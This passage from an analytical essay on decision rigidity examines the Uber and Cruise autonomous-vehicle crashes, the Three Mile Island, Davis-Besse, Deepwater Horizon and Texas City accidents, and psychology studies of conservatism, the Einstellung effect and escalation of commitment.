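The driving system relabeled the woman several times within a few seconds, and each change erased evidence it needed to plan the car's motion. Its labels depended too much on the latest reading, while its motion plan changed too slowly. Making the whole system more responsive would therefore have been a poor remedy. The system needed to keep its labels more stable, or at least keep the woman's history when her label changed, and to revise its plan sooner.

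The agent in this case is the whole vehicle, which recorded her positions with its sensors and, by design, discarded them. The planning software alone arguably did nothing wrong before 1.5 seconds. It had an estimate of an object outside the vehicle's path, and driving past such an object is normally right.

The planner could also have treated the changing classification as a reason to slow down a little. If the system classifies an object in the road as a vehicle, then as unknown, then as a bicycle, its prediction of where the object will go is probably unreliable. Slowing down would have left more time to respond. Whether this is practical depends on how often the system reclassifies harmless objects in the same way, because a car that slowed for all of them would be changing its plan needlessly along the whole route.

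Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 with redesigned software. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it would brake hard even if this could only reduce the force of the impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The limit at the time of the crash had been 45 mph.

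Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The newer version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, and avoided her. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail, and with several changes to the software. Because the new software recognised her so early, the simulation could not test how the software would respond to a hazard it recognised late.

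The SUV's factory-installed emergency braking was off during the crash. Uber and Volvo had considered it incompatible with the experimental system, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated how the factory braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. It would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. In 17 variations, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

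Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The 2.2-second limit therefore applies only to stopping before hitting her with the braking Uber allowed. After that point, harder braking could still have prevented much of the harm.

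### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane. A robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was travelling in that lane with nobody on board. It struck her, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. It filed a redacted version of Exponent's analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission, attached to a law firm's report on how Cruise had dealt with regulators (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines in the two reports. In the table below, time zero is when the robotaxi first touched the woman.

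| Seconds | Sensed | Estimate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The woman and the Nissan | Their predicted paths could meet, but neither conflicts with the robotaxi's path | Continues to accelerate |
| −2.9 | A camera captures the Nissan hitting her | Neither will enter the robotaxi's lane | Continues at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Tracks her only intermittently | Speeds up slightly |
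| −0.25 | Something occupies the road ahead | An unidentified object | Brakes and steers right |
| 0 | Contact, with only her raised leg in view of the lidar | A side impact | Continues braking from 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her and the anti-lock brakes activate | A side impact | Continues braking |
| 1.78 to 1.83 | Her feet and lower legs are in a camera's view | A side impact, and not yet in an acceptable stopping place | Stops and sets off again |
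| 3.8 | Her body resists the movement and traction control activates | No track of a pedestrian | Continues pulling over |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel's rotation no longer matches the others | A degraded vehicle | Starts to stop |
| 8.8 | No new detection listed | No new estimate listed | Comes to rest |

Two decisions need separate judgements: driving on after the Nissan hit the woman, and pulling over after the robotaxi hit her.

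Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting a woman if it had requested braking by 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed in its lane. It requested braking about half a second after that point. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision, because drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to hazards they expect. Koopman stresses that the robotaxi could still physically have stopped in time.

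If the evidence began only when the woman landed in the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi had no time to act on it. It would then have been slow, but calling it rigid would be harsh. The case for rigidity depends on the earlier collision, when the Nissan hit her. The robotaxi had tracked both the woman and the Nissan up to that point, and its camera captured the impact. A person hit by a car in the next lane may end up almost anywhere, including in the robotaxi's path.

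Based on the recorded speeds, the robotaxi was then about 23 m from where it later hit her. It could have stopped in that distance by braking gently, at about 1.4 m/s², a fifth of the braking used in the earlier example. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted to the Nissan's impact.

The robotaxi did not react because its planning checked only whether either road user would cross its own path, not whether the two might hit each other. According to Koopman, Cruise staff used words such as "unrealistic" about tracking a pedestrian through such an impact. Although this sequence was rare, a designer can make a vehicle slow down beside a collision without foreseeing exactly how a person will fall.

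The decision to pull over is much stronger evidence of rigidity. After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based partly on what the vehicle had hit and where. A frontal impact with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop. The software classified this one as a side impact, so it pulled over to the outermost lane instead.

The software got the location of the impact wrong because it relied on where it had been tracking objects just before contact. At that moment the bodywork hid most of the woman from the lidar. Only her raised leg was visible, bent out towards the next lane, so the tracking data put her at the vehicle's side. Exponent found that the software's intermittent labelling of her did not matter at this stage, because it treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle as a pedestrian.

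The robotaxi had stopped in the outermost lane, where the pull-over manoeuvre was supposed to end. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the location as a stopping place. The vehicle set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

### Where the robotaxi lost the evidence

The side-impact classification was partly a bad first decision. The robotaxi had braked for something in front of it a quarter of a second before contact, which was already evidence against a side impact. More evidence arrived after the decision, but the software lost it in several places.

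The left wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the vehicle's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Because the software used tracks to locate people, this detection did not affect its estimate of where she was.

The anti-lock brakes activated when the front wheel ran over her, but hard braking can also activate them. The traction-control event at 3.8 seconds was stronger evidence, because something was holding the robotaxi back as it moved slowly along an ordinary street, just after it had hit an object that it was treating as a pedestrian.

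Another part of the software, which monitored the vehicle for malfunctions, did respond to the wheels. When one wheel's rotation differed too much from the others', it put the vehicle into a "degraded state", which Cruise defined as the presence of one or more failures, and made it stop. The monitor could therefore classify evidence of a trapped person only as a fault in the car. Koopman notes that the stop probably kept the woman from being dragged farther, since the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet. But the robotaxi stopped without correcting its estimate of where she was, and with a different pattern of wheel slip it might not have stopped so soon.

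The robotaxi should have needed very little evidence to stay where it was, because dragging a person is far worse than blocking a lane. Suppose it is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. By the formula for the revision threshold, the vehicle should then remain still if the probability that someone is underneath it exceeds about 0.1%. The robotaxi had hit an unidentified object at 18.6 mph and lost track of it, so no sensible estimate could be lower than that. It could have stayed still from 1.78 seconds onwards, and every foot it moved after that added to the harm.

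Pulling over is meant to clear the traffic lane, where a stopped robotaxi can cause further collisions or hold up an ambulance. Residents and city officials had already criticised Cruise for vehicles that blocked streets, and Koopman conjectures that this pressure may have influenced the design. He accepts that clearing the lane quickly is generally desirable, but recommends that a vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. Cruise's remote staff connected to the robotaxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. A short wait would have let them see and hear what had happened before the vehicle moved.

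Exponent's comparison with a human driver is also less favourable to the robotaxi here than for the first impact. Exponent concluded that an alert, attentive driver would have been aware of an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without investigating. Being unsure what they had hit would have been reason enough to investigate, even if they did not know that a person was under the car.

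### The recall

Cruise accepted that the robotaxi had misclassified the impact and named the map error as a contributing factor. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units of its driverless software and located the defect in the part that detects collisions and chooses the response. According to the report, the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the vehicle's path. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

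That range is wide because the event is rare. Its rarity also makes ordinary driving a poor test of this kind of failure, since a fleet could drive millions of miles without showing whether its software would revise a mistaken account of a collision. Cruise had to search its historical driving data and run simulations to look for comparable situations.

The company developed a software update and reported that it would have kept the robotaxi stationary on 2 October. It installed the update in its supervised test fleet and planned to install it in the driverless fleet before resuming service. The recall notice does not explain how the new software locates an impact, or whether the software can revise its classification when later evidence contradicts it. Software that classified this collision correctly at the start would have prevented the dragging, but it could still fail to revise a different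 mistake.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been investigating more broadly whether Cruise's vehicles took enough care around pedestrians. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), covers 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with one, three of which caused injuries. The vehicle had taken avoiding action in all five collisions. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, noting that the recall addressed behaviour after a collision and that Cruise had ceased operations. The recall did not address the robotaxi's failure to anticipate that the woman might land in its lane, and the updated software was never in driverless service long enough to check the company's claim.

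### A foot on the wrong pedal

Human drivers can also misread the result of their own action. Pedal misapplication is pressing one pedal while intending to press another, most dangerously the accelerator instead of the brake. Suppose a driver is slowly pulling into a parking space that faces a shop window 10 m away. She means to brake but presses the accelerator. The car speeds up, so she presses harder, which makes it speed up more.

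The driver decides to stop the car by pressing the pedal under her foot, which she mistakenly believes is the brake. The acceleration this causes is strong evidence against her belief. But she can keep believing it by assuming that the brakes have failed, in which case pressing harder would be a sensible thing to try.

When a driver presses the accelerator by mistake and thinks her brakes have failed, she can detect the error from the engine noise and the timing of the surge. If the brakes had failed, pressing the pedal would make little difference to the car's speed. Instead, the engine gets louder and the car surges each time she presses. She keeps pressing, even though each press gives her more evidence that she has the wrong pedal.

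The driver would do better to lift her foot completely. If it was on the accelerator, the engine stops speeding up the car and she can find the brake. If it was on a brake that had failed, she loses very little by releasing it briefly. Lifting her foot tests her belief that she is braking, but she will try it only if she considers that she might be on the wrong pedal.

Whether the driver is rigid depends on how long the episode lasts. If the car accelerates from a standstill at 3 m/s², it reaches the window in 2.6 seconds. To stop in time, she has to lift off the accelerator within about 1.8 seconds, assuming she takes half a second to move her foot and then brakes at 7 m/s². Exponent cites driving research in which most drivers take about 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Responding to a hazard is not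 quite the same as discovering a misplaced foot, but these times suggest that many drivers would hit the window before anyone could fairly expect them to have corrected the mistake. If she keeps pressing for five seconds across an open car park, she has had time to notice the surge and lift her foot, and the case meets all five tests.

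## Industrial accidents: how crews explained the evidence away

A driver with her foot on the wrong pedal has a few seconds to notice her mistake, but crews in nuclear plants and on oil rigs have held on to mistaken assessments for hours, with colleagues and instruments around them. They saw many of the readings that contradicted their assessments and discussed some at length, but they explained those readings away.

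### Three Mile Island, March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, was a pressurized-water reactor. Water flowed through its core in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The pressurizer was a tank connected to this loop, with water in the bottom and a cushion of steam at the top. Because the rest of the loop was normally full, operators used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole system held. They had no gauge for the level in the reactor itself.

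Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Without that water, the generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor's cooling loop, so the water in the loop became hotter and expanded. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to release the pressure. The reactor shut down automatically a few seconds later, but its fuel continued to give off heat. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and steam and water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of water, more than a third of its capacity.

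A leak at the top of the pressurizer makes the water level there misleading. As steam escapes, the pressure falls until the hot water elsewhere in the loop starts to boil. The steam bubbles take up much more room than the water they came from, so they push water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, where the level rises even though the total amount of water is falling.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, operator Edward Frederick shut one pump off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that, because the water level was rising fast, he was convinced that the pumps were adding too much water and that the system would soon "go solid", meaning fill with water and lose its steam cushion. Operators had learned to avoid this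 because pressure is hard to control in a completely full system.

About a minute after the operator cut the injection flow, water in the system began to boil. The boiling pushed the water level higher still, which seemed to confirm that he had been right. But the system was losing an average of 320 gallons a minute, and full injection would have supplied three times that amount. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the injection.

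Several other readings pointed to a leak.

| Time | Reading | What it pointed to | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve's light shows that its power is off | Only that the valve had received the signal to close | The valve had closed |
| From 2 minutes | Pressure falls while the pressurizer level rises | Steam escaping from the top of the pressurizer | Too much water was going in |
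| First two hours | The drain pipe below the valve reaches as much as 285°F (141°C) | Steam still flowing through the valve | The pipe often ran hot, and was still cooling after the valve had opened |
| 4:11 to 4:39 | An alarm for high water in the containment building's sump, then more than 6 feet of water there | A leak inside the building | They did not know the source, and stopped the sump pumps |
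| About 4:20 | A high neutron count in the core | Steam bubbles displacing water | They did not recognise its meaning |
| About 4:20 | Heat and pressure rise in the containment building | Steam escaping into the building | They turned on coolers and fans |
| Soon after 5:00 | The pumps circulating the coolant shake violently | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | They feared for the pumps and shut them down |

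The plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open about a year earlier. But the light showed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position, so it gave the same indication whether the valve had closed or stuck open.

The hot drain pipe was weaker evidence of an open valve than it seems. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close a backup valve, the block valve, at 130°F. But the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks because a valve was leaking slightly, so the crew had learned to ignore the high readings. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F. He also expected the pipe to stay hot for a while because the valve had opened once. That explanation became weaker over time, because leftover heat should have faded and the pipe stayed hot.

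The crew responded to several of the other readings without explaining them. They used fans to cool the containment building and switched off the shaking pumps, but neither action required them to work out what caused the heat or the shaking.

The crew did not need to be sure that the relief valve was stuck open before acting. Suppose that the valve sticks open once in every 100 openings, and that the hot pipe and the flooded sump were each three times as probable with the valve stuck as with it closed. If the two readings were independent, together they would raise the probability of a stuck valve to about 8%. By the threshold formula, even that low probability justified closing the block valve. Doing so would have done little harm, since the crew could reopen it and the pressurizer had other safety valves.

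### Who closed the block valve

The operators closed the block valve at 6:22, and nobody has settled whose idea it was. In a conference call shortly after 6:00, Leland Rogers, the site representative of Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, asked whether the valve was shut. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, did not know and sent someone to find out, and Rogers soon heard that it was shut. Frederick testified that an incoming shift supervisor had suggested closing it, and that the crew did so because they could think of nothing else to do.

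None of these accounts describes the original crew inferring from the readings that the relief valve was stuck. In two of them, the idea came from someone who had not spent the previous two hours in the control room.

Before the crew closed the valve, a few fuel rods had probably ruptured, by about 6:00, and the water had fallen below the top of the core, by 6:15. Closing the valve stopped the leak, but the crew did not restore full injection for almost another hour. They seem to have still believed that the system had plenty of water, which was why they had reduced injection. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core was uncovered.

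### The same mistake at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open on another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The pressurizer level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators shut off the emergency water injection. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the event had no serious consequences.

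Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that night, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that all five licensed operators involved either helped cut the injection or went along with it. They believed this was correct because they had learned to do it.

The crew trained on a simulator that got the physics wrong. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, its pressure and water level always moved in the same direction, and the simulation stopped if a trainee let the pressurizer fill completely. Derivan adds that anyone who broke the rule against filling it would fail the company's certification exam. The rule worked for a leak from a water-filled part of the loop, where level and pressure do fall together. Neither the company nor its trainers understood that a steam leak at the top of the pressurizer would raise the water level.

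An operator with this training would think a high level almost impossible during a leak. The reading would then be overwhelming evidence that there was no leak, and cutting the injection would follow from correct reasoning. The mistake was in the assumed likelihoods, which the operators had learned from the simulator.

Derivan eventually noticed that the pressure and the level were inconsistent. He gives several reasons for this. His boss took over one of the control panels, so he could stay back and watch the whole board, and a quiet period during the event gave him time to think. It was also his first reactor shutdown at a commercial plant, so he had no habits to rely on, and he became suspicious when the plant did not behave as he had been trained to expect. Even then, although he and his crew understood why the level was off the scale, they were reluctant to restart the injection because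 of the rule against filling the pressurizer.

The Davis-Besse crew was not necessarily better at revising its decisions than the crew at Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse was running at 9% of full power and Three Mile Island at 97%, so the Three Mile Island crew had much more heat to remove and less time to do it. Derivan himself thinks that crew hardly had a break between problems.

### Deepwater Horizon, April 2010

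On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP was in charge of the well, and Transocean ran the rig and employed the drilling crew. That evening oil and gas burst up the well and exploded, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reconstructs the test that should have warned the crew.

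Until then, the weight of the drilling mud had helped hold back the oil and gas. The crew was about to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, leaving the cement at the bottom of the well as the only barrier. A negative pressure test shows in advance whether the cement will hold. The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud upwards, then closes a rubber seal around the pipe at the seabed so that the mud above no longer presses on the well. They open the pipe at the rig until the pressure falls to zero, close it again, and watch the pressure, which should stay at zero if the cement is sound. If it climbs, or if fluid keeps flowing while the pipe is open, something is leaking into the well.

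The crew released the pressure three times, and each time it came back. The table gives the drill pipe's pressure in pounds per square inch (psi). The kill line is a separate pipe that runs from the rig and enters the well below the same seal.

| Time | What the crew did | Reading | Explanation or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:53 p.m. | Closed the seal | 2,325 psi, about 700 psi too high | Apparently none, as nobody seems to have calculated the right figure |
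| 4:58 | Opened the drill pipe, then closed it | Fell only to 260 psi, then rose to 1,262 psi | Fluid was leaking past the seal, so they tightened it |
| 5:26 | Opened the drill pipe again, then closed it | Fell to 0, then rose to 773 psi | Released the pressure again |
| 5:53 | Released the pressure through the kill line, then closed it | Fell almost to 0, then rose to 1,400 psi | A "bladder effect" |
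| 7:15 | Watched the open kill line for 30 minutes | No flow from the kill line, but still 1,400 psi on the drill pipe | The test had passed |

The crew's first explanation, a leaking seal, was a good one. They could see the fluid above the seal dropping, and some shone a flashlight down to look. A leak could have accounted for the odd pressures, and the crew tested this by fixing it and trying again. When the pressure still came back, they had evidence against their explanation. About 15 barrels of water had also come out, while a simple calculation would have predicted three to five.

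The 1,400 psi reading worried people on the rig. According to BP's interview notes and the testimony of a BP trainee, Jason Anderson of Transocean then said heavy mud above the seal was pressing on it and passing pressure into the well. He called this a bladder effect and said it happened all the time. The driller said he had seen it before too. Robert Kaluza, one of BP's two well site leaders, later told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen it so often, it must be real. Anderson died in the explosion, and Transocean disputes this account, but the three BP witnesses' accounts agree, and the investigators found nothing to contradict them.

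Every industry expert the investigators consulted said that the effect does not exist. Even if it did, releasing the pressure should have removed it, and the crew had already done that three times.

Donald Vidrine, the other well site leader, insisted on a new test on the kill line. He may have wanted to follow BP's permit, which named that line, but the crew had already ignored the permit by using the drill pipe for the first test, so he was probably also uneasy about the result. He kept talking about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny. But less than a barrel came out of the kill line, and after half an hour without flow or pressure he accepted the test as a success.

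The two lines opened into the same sealed space, so with seawater in both, their gauges should have agreed. A bladder effect would have put pressure on both. Because one gauge read 1,400 psi and the other read zero, something was probably blocking one line. A blocked kill line gives no flow whether or not the cement is sound, so the lack of flow was almost worthless as evidence, with a likelihood ratio near 1. The crew still accepted that result over a test that the well had failed three times.

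No one has established why the kill line showed nothing. BP had used an unusually thick fluid to separate the mud from the seawater. The fluid was leftover material for plugging cracks in rock, and BP used it this way to avoid disposing of it as hazardous waste. Some of it had leaked below the seal and may have clogged the line. Someone may also have closed a valve by mistake.

The crew could have helped to separate the explanations by opening the drill pipe again at the end of the test, measuring what came out, and closing it. Trapped pressure would have released a few barrels and not returned, while pressure from the oil reservoir would have kept the fluid flowing or built up again. This check could also have tested Kaluza's later version of the bladder effect, in which the pressure could build up but could not cause flow. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's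 *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) also concludes that opening the drill pipe at this point would probably have revealed the connection to the reservoir. To get a reliable reading from the kill line as well, the crew could have pumped more seawater to push the thick fluid back above the seal, then restarted the test.

Instead, the crew declared success at about 8 p.m. and went on replacing mud with seawater. Oil and gas began entering the well more than 50 minutes before they noticed at 9:40, when mud came out onto the rig.

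### Texas City, March 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped in far too much liquid. The tower overflowed, the vapour ignited, and 15 people died. The level instrument had misled the crew. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, it showed less than 10 feet of liquid, and falling, when the tower held about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read.

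The operators did not see most of the evidence that the tower was overfilling, so their error about the level was a failure of sensing. They did have the flow readings, which showed that liquid had been entering the tower for about three hours while almost none left. The tower had to be filling up. But the inflow and outflow appeared on different screens, and the control system did not calculate the difference. An operator would have had to think of comparing them while the level gauge showed nothing wrong. This is therefore a weaker case of decision rigidity than the other two, although the operators could have found the error from the flow readings.

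### The hindsight objection

Woods and Cook object to judging people from a list of the evidence that contradicted them. Such a list, of the readings that pointed to a leak, makes the crew at Three Mile Island look obtuse. People use what they know to pursue their goals, but they can notice, remember and consider only part of what might matter. Their actions can therefore be reasonable given what they are aware of and still be wrong. Woods and Cook call this local rationality. Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents and safety, likewise urges investigators to reconstruct how the situation looked to the people in it.

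Conditions in the control room support this objection. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. One shift supervisor testified that the room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind, and some of the relevant instruments were on the back of the control panel. The crew also had to find a different fault, two closed valves that kept emergency water from reaching the steam generators for the first eight minutes. A maintenance tag covered a light that would have shown that one of them was closed.

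So for each reading, an investigator has to ask whether the crew could see it and how a person with their training would have interpreted it.

The crew's reading of the pressurizer level isn't evidence of rigidity, because they had been trained to take a high level to mean plenty of water. Their response to the falling pressure is harder to excuse. Kunder said he had never seen high level and low pressure together, and the crew had never met the combination in the plant or on the simulator. Someone who sees something they were trained to think impossible has some reason to doubt the training, even without knowing what is wrong with it. But doubting it would have been hard at 4:05 in the morning with alarms sounding.

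The flooded sump is different because by 4:39 Frederick knew that more than 6 feet of water stood in the building and could not account for it. Even without understanding steam bubbles, he could see that the water must have come from somewhere, and the drain pipe was still hot. From about that time, the evidence that the relief valve was open was strong enough to justify trying the block valve, and the fuel was still intact. Three Mile Island therefore meets the five tests for decision rigidity, but the rigidity began later than the first missed warning.

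The defence that the evidence is clear only in hindsight is weaker for Macondo. The crew ran the test to see whether pressure would return, and it did. They stopped to argue about the 1,400 psi reading, so they knew at the time that it mattered. They could also have rejected the bladder effect without any special theory, because the pressure had persisted despite every attempt to release it.

Woods and Cook distinguish fixation from inexperience and lack of knowledge, but the Macondo crew had both problems. They lacked training in the test, and they also kept looking for a way to pass it. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that they apparently began by assuming that the cement was sound, then ran tests and proposed explanations until they had convinced themselves. Kaluza was probably sincere, since he was still defending the bladder effect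 and calling the results "rock solid" a week after the explosion.

### What the individuals could have changed

An investigator can separate a person's fixation from a fault in the system by asking what another crew would have done with the same training and instruments. Davis-Besse nearly provides that comparison for the cut in injection, because a different crew at a different plant did the same thing for the same reason. Replacing Frederick would therefore probably not have helped. Derivan argues from this that blaming operator error was unjust. His further claim, that investigators deliberately avoided naming the manufacturer's mistake, is speculation, but the evidence on training supports the rest of his argument.

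Comparison with other BP well site leaders suggests that the failure at Macondo was partly due to the individuals involved. The other leaders routinely calculated the expected pressures and volumes before a test. One said he always stayed on the rig floor from the start of preparations until he had approved the result. Kaluza was in his office for much of the preparation and may have missed several early anomalies.

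But BP had not required any of this. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and the crew's final written instructions did not say what pressures to expect, what counted as a failure, or what to do if the test failed. Transocean did not train its crews to interpret the test. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council found that nobody ashore had to review the results before work continued, even though the data were reaching shore. A BP engineer in Houston, who had the well's data on his screen, telephoned shortly before 9 p.m. Vidrine told him that there had been a problem with the test but the crew had resolved it.

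An organisation can also fail to revise a decision. After Davis-Besse, Babcock & Wilcox had reason to reconsider what it taught operators about a rising pressurizer level. Derivan describes an internal memo of 1 November 1977 that raised concerns about how the operators had stopped the injection. Nine days later, a colleague replied that the operators had acted correctly given their training. He still assumed that pressure and level would move together during a leak, which the event had disproved.

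Other warnings followed. A senior engineer at the company asked for clearer instructions 13 months before the accident at Three Mile Island and wrote that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. In April 1978, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, an electricity producer, sent the company his analysis of rising level and falling pressure and waited nine months for a reply. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, neither the company nor the nuclear regulator passed any of these warnings on to the companies running the reactors.

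The company had the evidence for a year and a half, with no alarms or overheating reactor to deal with, and did not change its training. That is stronger evidence of rigidity than anything the operators did in their first half hour. Changing the training would not have been difficult. Derivan recalls that after the accident, the company corrected the simulator's water level in less than a month.

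## Why people hold to a plan, and which procedures make them revise it

Stress doesn't explain why Babcock & Wilcox was so slow to change its training, but psychologists have found other causes of rigidity in simple laboratory tasks. People give evidence too little weight, stop looking for alternatives once a familiar method works, defend a choice because they made it, and become less sensitive to evidence once they have chosen.

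### Too little weight on each observation

The psychologist Ward Edwards used bags of poker chips to test how people revise probabilities. In an example from *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Asked for the probability that this is the mostly red bag, people typically answer between 0.7 and 0.8, but the correct answer is 0.97.

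Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the mostly red bag, and each blue chip has one of 3/7. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, in favour of the mostly red bag. Someone who answers 0.7 has moved only as far as a single red chip would justify. An answer of 0.75 gives the evidence about a third of its logarithmic weight, so this person revises even less than the half-weight agent in the braking example. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as a single observation should.

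He called this conservatism, and psychologists disagreed about its cause. People might misjudge how much one chip tells them, or judge each chip correctly but combine the evidence badly. They might also hold roughly the right belief but avoid stating extreme numbers. Wesley DuCharme (1970) found support for this last explanation, since people's stated odds were close to correct until the true odds reached about 10 to 1. People who are reluctant to say "97%" may still act promptly, so the bookbag results may exaggerate how slowly people would act on the same evidence.

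Conservatism can also be rational. Corner, Harris and Hahn, in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism* (2010), argue that people who doubt an experimenter's evidence are right to discount it. For such doubt to justify an answer of 0.75, a person would have to treat about two-thirds of the draws as no more informative than coin tosses. That is a lot of doubt to have about chips drawn from a bag, but it would be reasonable for a warning light that has often been wrong. An investigator can test this explanation by checking whether the person gave more weight to instruments with a better record.

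Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A supervisor who told a crew to treat all evidence as stronger than it seemed would therefore correct their response to strong evidence but worsen their overreaction to weak evidence.

### A familiar method that hides a better one

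Abraham Luchins gave people arithmetic puzzles about water jars in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942). In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 100. Several more puzzles with the same solution followed.

Luchins then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The long method still works, but it is easier to fill the first jar and pour off 3. Roughly four in five of those who had practised the long method used it again, while hardly any of those without the practice did. This was a little wasteful but not wrong, and reusing a reliable method saves thought. A later puzzle had jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The long method fails here because it gives 42, but subtracting 3 from 28 works. Well over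 half of the practised group did not solve it, although almost everyone without the practice did.

Expertise does not remove the effect. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed strong chess players a position with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who found the familiar sequence said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar one. When the experimenters changed the position so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, similar players found the shorter one.

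A person's sincere report that they considered alternatives is weak evidence that they did. An investigator should look for an action, such as reading a different gauge, that the person would have taken only if they had considered an alternative.

### Defending one's own choice

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as an executive dividing a company's research money. Half first chose which of two divisions would get $10 million. The others learned that a previous executive had made that choice. Each student then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

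Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $10 million. Staw concluded that people responsible for a failing choice invest more in it to justify themselves.

The result has not always been replicated. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) repeated Staw's procedure, tried similar decisions about advertising and product design, and found little sign of the effect. But Sleesman and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis of escalation studies found that personal responsibility is associated with greater commitment on average.

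Self-justification is only one possible explanation. Michael Bowen (1987) argued that many escalation experiments give people ambiguous feedback, so investing more could be a reasonable response. A division with falling sales, for example, might need more research. Ambiguity alone does not explain why the students in Staw's experiment who had made the original choice gave more than the others, since both groups read the same results. But those students had picked the division they thought more promising, while the others had inherited someone else's pick. The students who chose the division may have started with more confidence in it, and a more confident person should need more bad news to change course.

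In a nine-year field study of 132 Californian banks, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) found that after senior managers left, banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. The new managers may have found it easier to recognize the losses because they had not made the loans. But they also had a motive to blame early losses on their predecessors, so the study cannot show that the old managers were the biased ones.

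### After the moment of choice

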